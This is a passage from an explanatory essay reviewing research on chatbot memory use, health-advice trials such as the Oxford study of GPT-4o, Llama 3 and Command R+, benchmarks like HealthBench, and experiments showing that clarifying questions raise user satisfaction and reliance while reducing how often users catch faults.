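Many chatbots now store facts about their users between conversations, so the vegan host might not have to explain their diet each time. But a model may still fail to use a stored preference, or apply it where it isn't relevant.

In *UserBench*, Claude learned more of the travellers' preferences than GPT-4o but chose slightly fewer suitable options, which suggests that learning preferences is different from using them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the use of preferences more directly in *Trip+*. They gave 18 models a profile of the traveller, with details such as budget, mobility and preferred pace. The models then planned trips in China minute by minute and revised them as circumstances changed. They tended to produce plans that were feasible but exhausting, and that departed sharply from the profile.

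Missing information can't explain this, because the model was given the profile. A model may still have correctly identified that a traveller tires easily but failed to build a timetable around it, which is a planning problem rather than a misread intent. Also, the exhaustion judgments came from four other models playing the traveller, with human checks on 50 cases. Malaviya and colleagues saw a simpler version of the problem in GPT-4o. Even when told what the user wanted, it followed some preferences, including those about length and level of detail, much less reliably than others.

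Models also apply preferences where they are irrelevant. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people ignored an irrelevant memory in 86% of cases in one version of the test, while models did so in only 6% to 38%. In one example, a user asks for a gift for a cat, and the model suggests something suited to a party because of the user's stored taste for lively reunions. More capable models were worse at ignoring such facts. The study suggests that these models pay closer attention to everything in the prompt, which would also fit the way models keep using suggestions that a user has withdrawn.

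Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, found a similar trade-off when models wrote to other people on the user's behalf. Models that followed stored preferences more faithfully also applied them more often where they were inappropriate. Suppose a user likes jokes and emoji in the chatbot's replies. The model that follows this preference most faithfully may also be the most likely to put them in a letter to the tax office. Neither extended reasoning nor instructions to apply preferences selectively fully solved the problem.

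Some models can tell when a user's preference is relevant but still apply it when it isn't. *PairPref* (2026) uses 1,227 pairs of situations in which a preference should shape the answer to one but not the other. Models often picked the right reply from a set of options, but when they wrote their own, they often applied the preference in both situations. This resembles the gap between recognising an ambiguous question and asking about it. A multiple-choice test of memory can therefore overstate how well a chatbot judges when to use a preference in its own replies.

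*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tries to train this judgement directly. Users compare replies that draw on their stored information in different ways, and the researchers train a scoring model on their choices. This is more promising than rewarding every use of a memory, because people can find personal details in a reply distracting, flattering or intrusive. But the right use depends on the request. If a user is vegan, the chatbot should take that into account when planning a menu for their own birthday, but perhaps not when planning one for their parents, and it may have to ask who is coming.

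## Health questions from the public

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Bad health advice can be harder to recognize than, say, an unsuitable dinner menu, which a host will usually notice. Someone who describes a headache and gets reassuring but dangerous advice may not realize it is dangerous, because judging the advice takes the medical knowledge they were asking for.

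In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at the University of Oxford to see whether chatbots help with such questions. Each participant read about a patient and used either a chatbot or their usual sources to decide what care the patient needed.

### Ten scenarios, four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions including a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The scenarios contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

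The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Participants worked through one or two scenarios each, giving 600 answers per group. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' lists counted as correct. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

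| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3, given the full scenario | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+, given the full scenario | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 40–48% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

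The range in the last row is an estimate. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the figure above 40%. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a figure of at most about 48%.

People therefore identified conditions less well with a chatbot than without one. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. However, the gap between the models alone and the people using them is probably smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a longer list was more likely to succeed. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model working alone may have listed more.

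When choosing a level of care, the models were wrong about 44% of the time even when given every detail, so missing information can explain only some of the users' wrong decisions. The difference between Llama 3 alone and its users wasn't statistically significant, but GPT-4o alone chose correctly more often than its users by at least 20 percentage points. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Using a chatbot didn't make these decisions measurably worse than using a search engine.

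### What users left out

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user who asked Command R+ about the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which would have pointed towards gallstones.

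Science News describes two people who asked GPT-4o about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek emergency care. The other had a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient.

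Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but the second user left out that the headache came on suddenly, the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked how it started. GPT-4o gave its advice without knowing, perhaps because nothing in the message looked incomplete. A model can always find a plausible explanation for a terrible headache with a stiff neck. The wording may also have made no difference, since models vary from one run to the next and GPT-4o might have given either answer to either message.

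Models also failed for reasons other than missing details. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user supplied more information. In another two, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that wasn't central to the scenario. One model recommended part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Users also narrowed the answers themselves with questions like "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have deliberately withheld symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions.

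The participants were reading about symptoms instead of having them, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to mention it, but has no written description to copy from and may be in too much pain to explain things in order.

### Right suggestions that went unused

A rival explanation, which the conversations also support, is that the chatbots gave good advice and people didn't take it. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average was about 69%, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers named a relevant condition.

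So on these numbers, failing to get a correct suggestion accounted for about 26 points of the loss, and failing to use one accounted for at least 34. At most about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one.

Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, so it is harsh to say that users ignored good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and users, who had no medical training, got little help in choosing between them. Of the conditions that users finally named, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

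The two losses may also share a cause. If the user mentions that the headache was sudden, the model's reply can state plainly that this is an emergency. Without that detail, the reply may list several possibilities and leave the choice to the user. Researchers can't tell from the trial how much of the second loss arose this way, but they could find out by giving the models complete information and then having people read the replies.

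The control group did better even though search queries are usually short and incomplete. A likely reason is that a web page about a condition lists its symptoms, so readers can compare the list with what they know about the patient, including details they left out of the search. A chatbot bases its reply on what the user has typed, so if the user didn't mention that the headache was sudden, the reply may not bring it up.

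### Real people and simulated patients

The simulated users in the multi-turn experiments always revealed every detail in the end. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations, which let them compare such simulations with real people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

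Real people were no more likely to do well at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did well. Medical exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using that model succeeded on the matching scenario. A developer who relied on either test would have overestimated how well people would do and wouldn't have known which complaints were risky.

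The trial is valuable beyond medicine because it shows real people leaving out details that a model needed. Here the omission could lead to a wrong decision about whether to go to hospital, which is more serious than having to spend a minute rewording a request.

### Models from 2024

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were about two years old by the end of 2026. Adam Mahdi, who leads the Oxford group, told Science News that the models were state of the art at the time and that the problem was the interaction, not their medical knowledge. If so, more medical knowledge wouldn't help much with identifying conditions, which the three models already did almost perfectly, but it could still help with choosing the level of care.

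A model that asks more questions might help with both. GPT-5 asked clarifying questions far more often than GPT-4o in HumanAgencyBench, so repeating the trial with newer models could produce different results. But the benchmark's requests had obvious gaps, unlike the message about the terrible headache. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

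### A chatbot that asks first

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested the Wayfinding AI, a Google chatbot designed to ask for missing details. People used it for their own health questions, such as unexplained weight gain, tinnitus or a child's fussiness. The researchers first interviewed 33 Americans in three rounds as they tried successive prototypes. They then had 130 others compare the final version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was built from.

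In the first round, ten people tried two prototypes. One gave possible causes immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the second. One said it was more like talking to a doctor, and that he felt more confident because it asked for more information first. Everyone in this round wanted an explanation for their symptoms, and a doctor would also begin with questions in that situation.

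In the final study, each of the 130 participants spent at least three minutes with each chatbot, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for Gemini. When participants compared the two directly, the results were:

| Preferred the Wayfinding AI | No clear preference |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Ease of use |
| Relevance of the questions asked | Efficiency |
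| Fit with the person's situation | Help in achieving their goal |
| Understanding of their goal | Which one to use next time |

The last item on the right is surprising, because people who found one chatbot more helpful might be expected to choose it again. Perhaps they liked the questions for this problem but didn't want to answer more for every future one. The paper's introduction also lists efficiency among the significant preferences, but it was significant only in the satisfaction ratings people gave after using each chatbot, not in the direct comparison.

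When people wanted to know the cause of symptoms, their conversations were longer with the Wayfinding AI than with Gemini, averaging 4.96 turns compared with 3.29. On other topics, such as diets or vaccines, conversations with the Wayfinding AI were shorter (3.43 turns compared with 4.44), although that difference could be due to chance.

Sayres and colleagues note that the final version also had a different layout, with the answer in one column and the questions in another, so the questions may not fully explain the results. A bigger limitation is that nobody checked whether the advice was correct or led to better decisions. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical use, even though they had identified fewer relevant conditions. People can evidently be pleased with a chatbot that has not helped them. The Google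 results therefore show that many people welcome questions about their health, without showing that the questions make them safer.

### Unnoticed and unwanted questions

People in the Google study overlooked clarifying questions more often than they complained about them. In the second round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the questions. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues blame long replies with questions scattered through them. However, they attribute these replies to the ordinary model in their results section and to the Wayfinding AI in their discussion. In later versions, the researchers put the questions in a fixed place, and people began answering them again.

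Others did not find the questions useful. Three participants in the second round preferred the ordinary model because its answers seemed comprehensive and they had nothing to narrow down. Their conversations tended to end after a turn or two. A woman who had asked about osteoporosis showed the clearest irritation. When the chatbot's questions seemed to rest on a wrong assumption, she told it she was 56 and that it should be more specific. In the first round, many people already had a diagnosis in mind and wanted to know how to manage the condition, but the chatbot kept looking for causes.

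One first-round conversation shows that asking questions is useful but can be done clumsily. A man asked for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The chatbot replied with three questions, including whether he took any medication. He answered only the first, giving his platelet count as 642,000, which is high. The chatbot then asked about infections, inflammatory conditions and bleeding, three questions at a time, and he answered only one each time. He didn't mention until his fifth message that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts.

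That fact changed the conversation, and he might never have volunteered it. But when he then said that his count had been 425,000 at his last appointment, the chatbot concluded that it was rising despite the drug. He had to explain that it had fallen from 642,000 to 425,000. His two messages could be read either way, and the chatbot had assumed the worrying order without checking. It had also started questioning him without first giving him what he had asked for in his first message. A better reply would have stated the normal range in one line and then asked why he wanted to know.

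### Points for asking

OpenAI measures this behaviour with HealthBench, a public test it introduced in May 2025. The test contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model has to reply to the last message in each. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on the test, and each conversation has its own checklist. Each checklist item is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if the reply does something harmful. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes in the test, including context-seeking and emergency referrals.

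GPT-4.1 decides which items a reply meets. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the score is then

score = points earned ÷ maximum possible points.

In an invented example, the checklist for the terrible headache gives 9 points for asking how quickly it started, 8 for saying which signs need emergency care and 3 for explaining other possible causes. A reply that covers the emergency signs and other causes but doesn't include the question scores 11 out of 20, or 0.55. A reply that includes the question and the emergency signs scores 0.85. The checklist therefore gives credit for asking, which ordinary preference ratings fail to do. But a reply with only the question scores 0.45, less than the first reply's 0.55. With weights like these, the prototype that eight of ten people preferred in Google's first round would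 score badly on its opening turn.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives these scores for the models behind ChatGPT, out of 100:

| Model | HealthBench | Before length adjustment | Average reply, in characters | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 47.9 | 1,724 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 50.9 | 1,922 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.3 | 50.7 | 1,567 | 28.7 |
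| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 52.1 | 1,514 | 31.4 |

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet items on the checklist. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. The adjustment accounts for about two-thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna's improvement comes entirely from shorter replies, since its unadjusted score is slightly lower. The gains on HealthBench Hard, a set of more difficult conversations, are larger and mostly remain without the adjustment.

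These scores combine all seven themes, so they don't show whether the newer models ask better questions. A model could score higher by explaining things more clearly, without asking more questions. Comparisons with older models are also unreliable. In an earlier OpenAI chart, o3 scored 59.8%, more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored before adjustment. Longer replies or different test settings may explain this, although GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, scored only 32.0% in the same chart, which suggests great progress since. Test settings can affect results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a correction to that model's HealthBench results after a misconfigured test.

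More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which had doctors write replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other doctors then judged these replies alongside those of several models. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than older models or the doctors to reply without seeking necessary context. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the doctors were at a disadvantage. They can ask several questions in a consultation, but someone told to write a single reply will probably try to answer rather than ask.

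Neither HealthBench nor this comparison covers what the user does after the model replies. A model can earn full marks for ending a long answer with a good question, even though most people in Google's second round never answered such questions.

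## Clarifying questions, satisfaction and trust

A missed intent usually wastes a turn or two, but it does more harm if the user stops trusting the chatbot or gives up on it. Clarifying questions should prevent some misreadings, but they also change how people treat the answer that follows. Distinguishing trust from reliance helps explain this change. Trust is the belief that a system will serve its user well, while reliance means acting on its output, with or without checking it. A person can rely on a chatbot without trusting it much, for example by pasting in a reply because a deadline is close.

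### Frustration and giving up

For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about chatbot conversations that had gone wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research. The other five, including school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like clothing recommendations and general facts. Ten of the 16 named loss of context as a problem, meaning that the chatbot gradually drifts from the original goal. These users had usually stated their goal, so the problem is more like the failures in long conversations than those caused by a vague first request. But several also complained that chatbots don't ask clarifying questions, and one said Cursor, a coding assistant, "just takes your command as law".

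Many experienced users first repeated or reworded the request. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. One stopped giving feedback once a chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up. Some hadn't known that they could tell a chatbot what was wrong with its answer, and one said ChatGPT "never asked me to". This may help explain why so many complaints in Kim and colleagues' study stayed unresolved. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues added six aids to a chat interface, each meant to address an obstacle identified in the interviews. The 20 participants gave more frequent and better feedback with this interface than with ordinary ChatGPT.

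In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026) watched 21 students and five professional programmers use ChatGPT to build a web page. Vague prompts contributed to 22 failures. One participant asked, "How do I create a webpage in HTML?" and got a long general answer that didn't fit the task. Two others used the word "block" for a section of the page, and ChatGPT gave them unrelated solutions without asking what they meant. Another asked how to change the size of some text and got an advanced technique when one simple line would have been enough.

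Those sessions used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the researchers repeated the study with six people and GPT-5.1. Overcomplicated answers fell from 19 to one. Irrelevant answers rose from seven to ten, even with far fewer participants. Six people are too few to show that the newer model misreads requests more often, but the results do show that it still misreads some.

In the original study, 17 of the 26 participants gave up on ChatGPT at some point, and the odds of giving up were 11 times as high when its answers were unhelpful. The researchers identified these cases partly by asking afterwards, "At which points did you want to give up on using ChatGPT?" This question implies that participants had wanted to give up, but the researchers also checked the replies against recordings. They also report that each additional prompt made giving up 17% less likely, though this may only be because people who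 have given up stop writing prompts.

In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Students who had to revise prompts, expressed frustration or asked for clarification were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. The strongest predictor of a student returning the following week was an apology from ChatGPT.

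Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding when a chatbot acknowledges and repairs a mistake. That is possible, but ChatGPT mostly apologises when someone complains, and students who complain may already be more committed than those who quietly leave. An apology without a repair can also annoy people. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues described a chatbot that apologised and then repeated the same answer.

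The interviews and observations record frustration and abandonment, and the logs record use, but none of them measures trust. People also stop using a chatbot for reasons unrelated to trust, such as the end of a course. Tie and colleagues write that ChatGPT's inconsistency led to "user distrust", but they base this on a participant who couldn't tell whether the prompts or ChatGPT were at fault, which is different from believing that ChatGPT would fail again.

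### How much trust a misreading costs

No published experiment seems to have measured people's trust in a modern chatbot before and after it misread their request. The closest evidence concerns other failures, such as invented facts, or hallucinations. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Participants were recalling their reactions, and some had learned about hallucinations only from an example in the survey.

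The figures may not apply to missed intent. A misreading may do less damage than a false claim because users usually notice it sooner, but misreadings may also happen more often. The damage may also depend on how the user explains the mistake. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* distinguishes between damage to trust caused by incompetence, dishonesty and neglect. Lamb on the vegan host's menu looks like a bad guess if the host never mentioned the diet, but it may feel like neglect if the host has mentioned it twice.

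*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) measured trust in an experiment with robots, but only after the interaction. People trusted a robot that responded to their emotions more than one that didn't, and this advantage seemed to shrink as communication broke down more often. With only 29 people, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect or the opposite effect.

### What people do after a question

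The effect of asking users clarifying questions is better documented. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment and arranging a group dinner. Half the participants got an answer immediately, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the request left open. In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, but the request didn't say whether they wanted to install it themselves or pay someone, and the chatbot could ask. A faulty answer matched the preference but didn't meet the requirement. For example, the chatbot recommended that the user install the lock themselves but mentioned that a bracket would take two weeks to arrive.

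Each participant made three of the six decisions. One of the three answers was correct, and the other two each contained one such fault. The researchers had prepared all the paragraphs in advance, so faulty answers were about as long and well written as correct ones. Anyone could spot the fault by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on screen. Participants then either accepted the answer or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

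| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | 0.024 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Faulty paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Fault named in the written request | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
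| Felt understood (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |

People who had answered clarifying questions were happier and felt better understood. Both differences were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The effect on reading time was larger, at 0.54 standard deviations. Acceptance of answers, correct and faulty combined, rose from 46% to 60%, an effect of 0.38. These participants also opened the answers' sources slightly less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

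The table is weaker evidence than it seems for the simplest explanation, that questions made people careless. Participants could reject an answer because of a preference as well as a fault. Without questions, the researchers chose all three preferences at random, so an answer matched everything a participant wanted only one time in eight. With two questions, only the third preference was random, so the answer matched everything half the time. People who had answered questions therefore had fewer reasons to ask for changes, and requests based on preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. This could account for part of the rise in accepted faulty answers.

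The two measures that follow the fault itself moved in the same direction, as did participants' later accounts, but none of these differences was statistically significant. After the researchers explained each fault, people who had not been asked questions said they had noticed it in 50% of cases, compared with 40% for those who had been asked. With more participants, these gaps might have become clear or disappeared.

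### Faults close to the question

The location of the fault provides stronger evidence. The chatbot asked about two of the three parts of each decision. For each person who answered its questions, one fault was in a part it had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't.

| Measure | No questions | Questions, fault in another part | Questions, fault in a part they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
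| Faulty answer accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Faulty paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Fault named in the written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |

People who had answered questions caught the fault about as often as those who had answered none, as long as it was in a part that no question had covered. They named it much less often when a question had covered that part. The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant in all three rows. The third row is the most convincing because a request that names the fault shows that the person found it, whereas someone who only dislikes an option can ask for another without mentioning the deadline.

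Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, based on Clark and Brennan's idea of grounding, is that someone who has said "I'll fit it myself" and sees that choice in the answer may feel that installation is settled, including the deadline, which the question didn't cover. The second is that the paragraph seems well considered because it fits the person's wishes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every question also led to a better-fitting paragraph. Testing a chatbot that matched the same preferences from stored memory, without asking, would show how much of the effect comes from the question itself.

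Participants may also have read faster because the questions had already introduced them to the options. That could explain why they spent less time reading correct answers, but not why they missed more faults in the parts they had discussed.

Participants sent a request that the researchers had written, and their decisions had no real consequences, such as a lock arriving late. People might check more carefully when their own money is at stake. On the other hand, the instructions told participants to compare each answer with the requirements, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't tell its users to do. Even so, participants who had answered no questions named the fault in only 38% of faulty answers.

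### Reliance can rise without trust

Despite these changes in behaviour, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three general questions about trust. A company using a trust survey to look for over-reliance would have missed the change. Yet 81% of the participants who had answered clarifying questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more. They may have trusted that particular answer more without changing their opinion of the assistant, or they may have misjudged the questions' effect. The evidence on trust is mixed, as Zheng and colleagues report that an experiment by Jung and colleagues, also from 2026, found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but demand more mental effort.

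Reliance is justified when people accept correct answers and reject faulty ones. After clarifying questions, participants accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers, but also 13 points more of the faulty ones. They became more willing to accept answers in general, while their ability to tell correct from faulty ones hardly changed overall.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 answers are faulty and people accept answers at the rates in the experiment. They would accept about 55 correct and 4 faulty answers without clarifying questions, and about 68 correct and 5 faulty answers with them. The faulty share of accepted answers rises only slightly, from 6.6% to 7.1%, while many more people get an answer they can use at once. That is a worthwhile trade-off when choosing earbuds, but if one accepted fault could do serious harm, the rise from 4 to 5 may matter more than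 the 13 extra correct answers.

The calculation assumes that clarifying questions don't change the number of faulty answers. They should often reduce it, since they give the model more information. But the planted faults broke requirements that the user had already stated, so asking about preferences wouldn't prevent them.

Satisfaction is an equally poor guide to quality in older research on search. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when they didn't improve the results. The Oxford health trial found a similar gap between approval and results. A chatbot rewarded only for satisfaction could therefore learn to ask questions that make people feel understood but do little to improve its answers.

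Conversation may add to the effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions, discussed them with a language model and could then change their answers. These conversations were substantially more persuasive than fixed hints or discussions with another person. In one conversation, a model that had been right four times in a row talked a participant out of a correct answer. The experiment varied the accuracy of advice and did not test misread requests, but it suggests that people need a reason to keep checking an assistant that has been helpful so far.

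### When people don't want to be asked

Zheng and colleagues' participants rated the clarifying questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them was an effort. But the researchers had screened the questions for relevance, and participants only had to pick one of two options. Everyone in that group got exactly two questions, so the experiment can't show how many would become a nuisance.

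How often an assistant asks clarifying questions also depends on who writes the request. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals used an assistant that turns ordinary language into database queries. It asked for clarification on 1.8% of the detailed requests that the researchers had prepared, but on 24.8% of those the professionals wrote themselves. Experiments with prepared requests can therefore make clarifying questions seem much rarer than they will be for users.

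*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how programmers reacted when an assistant interrupted their normal work. The assistant offered guidance after an ambiguous request, after the programmer rejected one of its edits, and after the programmer saved a finished set of changes. These offers demanded attention much as clarifying questions do, though they were not strictly the same thing.

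| When the assistant stepped in | Times | Programmer took up the offer | Programmer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
| After a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | not reported |

Programmers ignored the remaining 31% of offers made after an ambiguous request. One was surprised that the assistant needed more than the word "simplify" to act. Kuo and colleagues conclude that interruptions work best at natural breaks, but the difference between 46% and 52% is too small to show this with so few cases. More clearly, people disliked offers made after a rejected edit, and one compared them to advertising. This is awkward for designers, because a rejected answer is one of the best signs that the assistant has misread the user's intent.

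The numbers come from only 18 computers, eight of which were still active on the fifth day. People who found the interruptions annoying may have been the first to stop, so the later figures could be too favourable.

Users can also dislike a question because it is too vague or because they can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, contrasts "Can you provide more details?" with a question about the internal state of a cache manager. Anybody can answer the first, but they won't know from the question which details would help. The second is specific, but most users don't know the answer. For the dinner request, "Does anyone have a nut allergy?" avoids both problems, since it is specific and the host can answer it or find out.

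People are also selective about asking each other clarifying questions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) gave participants situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list them all or ask what the customer is in the mood for. Participants chose to ask more often when they were unsure of the customer's goal, and their choice also depended on the drawbacks of the other replies. This matches the rule in the discussion of training for when a question is worth asking.

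*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task seldom asked about ambiguous wording. When they did ask a question, it was often to check whether something they had already done was right. The language models in the study did not follow this pattern.

### Showing the guess

Several designs let a chatbot do the same, giving the user something to check instead of a question to answer first. The simplest is to state the assumption. A menu could begin "For four people with no allergies or dietary restrictions", and the vegan host would see the mistake before reading the rest. If the guess is right, reading the line takes only a second. It has to be short and come first because people skim, which led some of the programmers in Tie and colleagues' study to miss details they needed. *ECLAIR* (2025) describes an assistant for Adobe's business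 software that sometimes answers first and then tells the user that the question could have meant something else.

A chatbot can also show two or three readings of a request. Saparina and Lapata compared replies that label each answer with its reading and replies that only list the answers. One unlabelled list contained "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire". A user who doesn't already know the history has no way to choose among them. With labels, the user only has to recognise what they meant, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

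*PleaSQLarify* (2026) tested this with database queries, where a user may not realise that a request has several meanings. Participants could consistently steer the system towards what they wanted when they saw the possible meanings and what each would return. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes AmbigChat, which arranges the meanings of a vague question as a tree, so the user can narrow them down step by step before getting an answer. The dinner request has too many meanings for either design.

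For requests like that, an editable draft is more practical. The chatbot makes a first attempt and displays the choices behind it, such as number of guests, diet and budget, as fields the user can change. *Intent Tagging* (2025) tested a similar design for making slides. On a six-point scale, participants rated it 2.67 points higher than a chat interface for control and 1.83 points higher for ease of communicating what they wanted. Their awareness of their own intentions also scored 1.58 points higher, which could help people like the essay writer who don't yet know what they want. The smallest gain, 0.92 points, was for how well the slides matched their expectations.

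The chat interface in that comparison often replied that it didn't recognise the user's wording as a request it could handle, so a current chatbot would probably have narrowed the gap. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) found a similar benefit when people designed app screens. Participants rated the system's understanding of their intentions at 5.79 out of 7 with editable fields and 4.36 with plain chat. One participant liked that a paragraph "became checkable items I can tweak".

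*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) applies the same idea to the conversation by letting users correct or remove an earlier assumption instead of adding another message about it. Since models tend to keep relying on early guesses, deleting a guess should work better than contradicting it.

Companies also combine these designs. Glean, which sells an assistant for office work, describes a system that shows one to three questions with clickable options, a box for other answers and a Skip button. If the user skips, the assistant continues with default choices and reflects the skipped questions in its output, so people in a hurry lose less time. But Zheng and colleagues also used clickable questions about preferences, so people who answer them may check the related parts of the result less carefully.

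We can't tell from users' ratings of control and understanding which design keeps them checking. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also felt better understood, but they missed more faults in the parts they had discussed. Highlighting can misdirect attention too. In pilot tests for *Semantic Commit* (2025), a tool that helps people update long lists of instructions for an AI, users sometimes stopped inspecting any cards except those coloured to mark possible conflicts. A menu with an editable field for diet might likewise draw attention away from the budget.

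Zheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should show which requirements it has checked, and take extra care with the parts it has asked about. For the smart lock, it could put each requirement beside the matching detail: "Installed within one week: bracket arrives in two weeks." Even someone skimming would probably notice the conflict. A bare tick next to "installed within one week" would be worse than no tick if the model hadn't compared the dates, because it would give the user another reason not to check.
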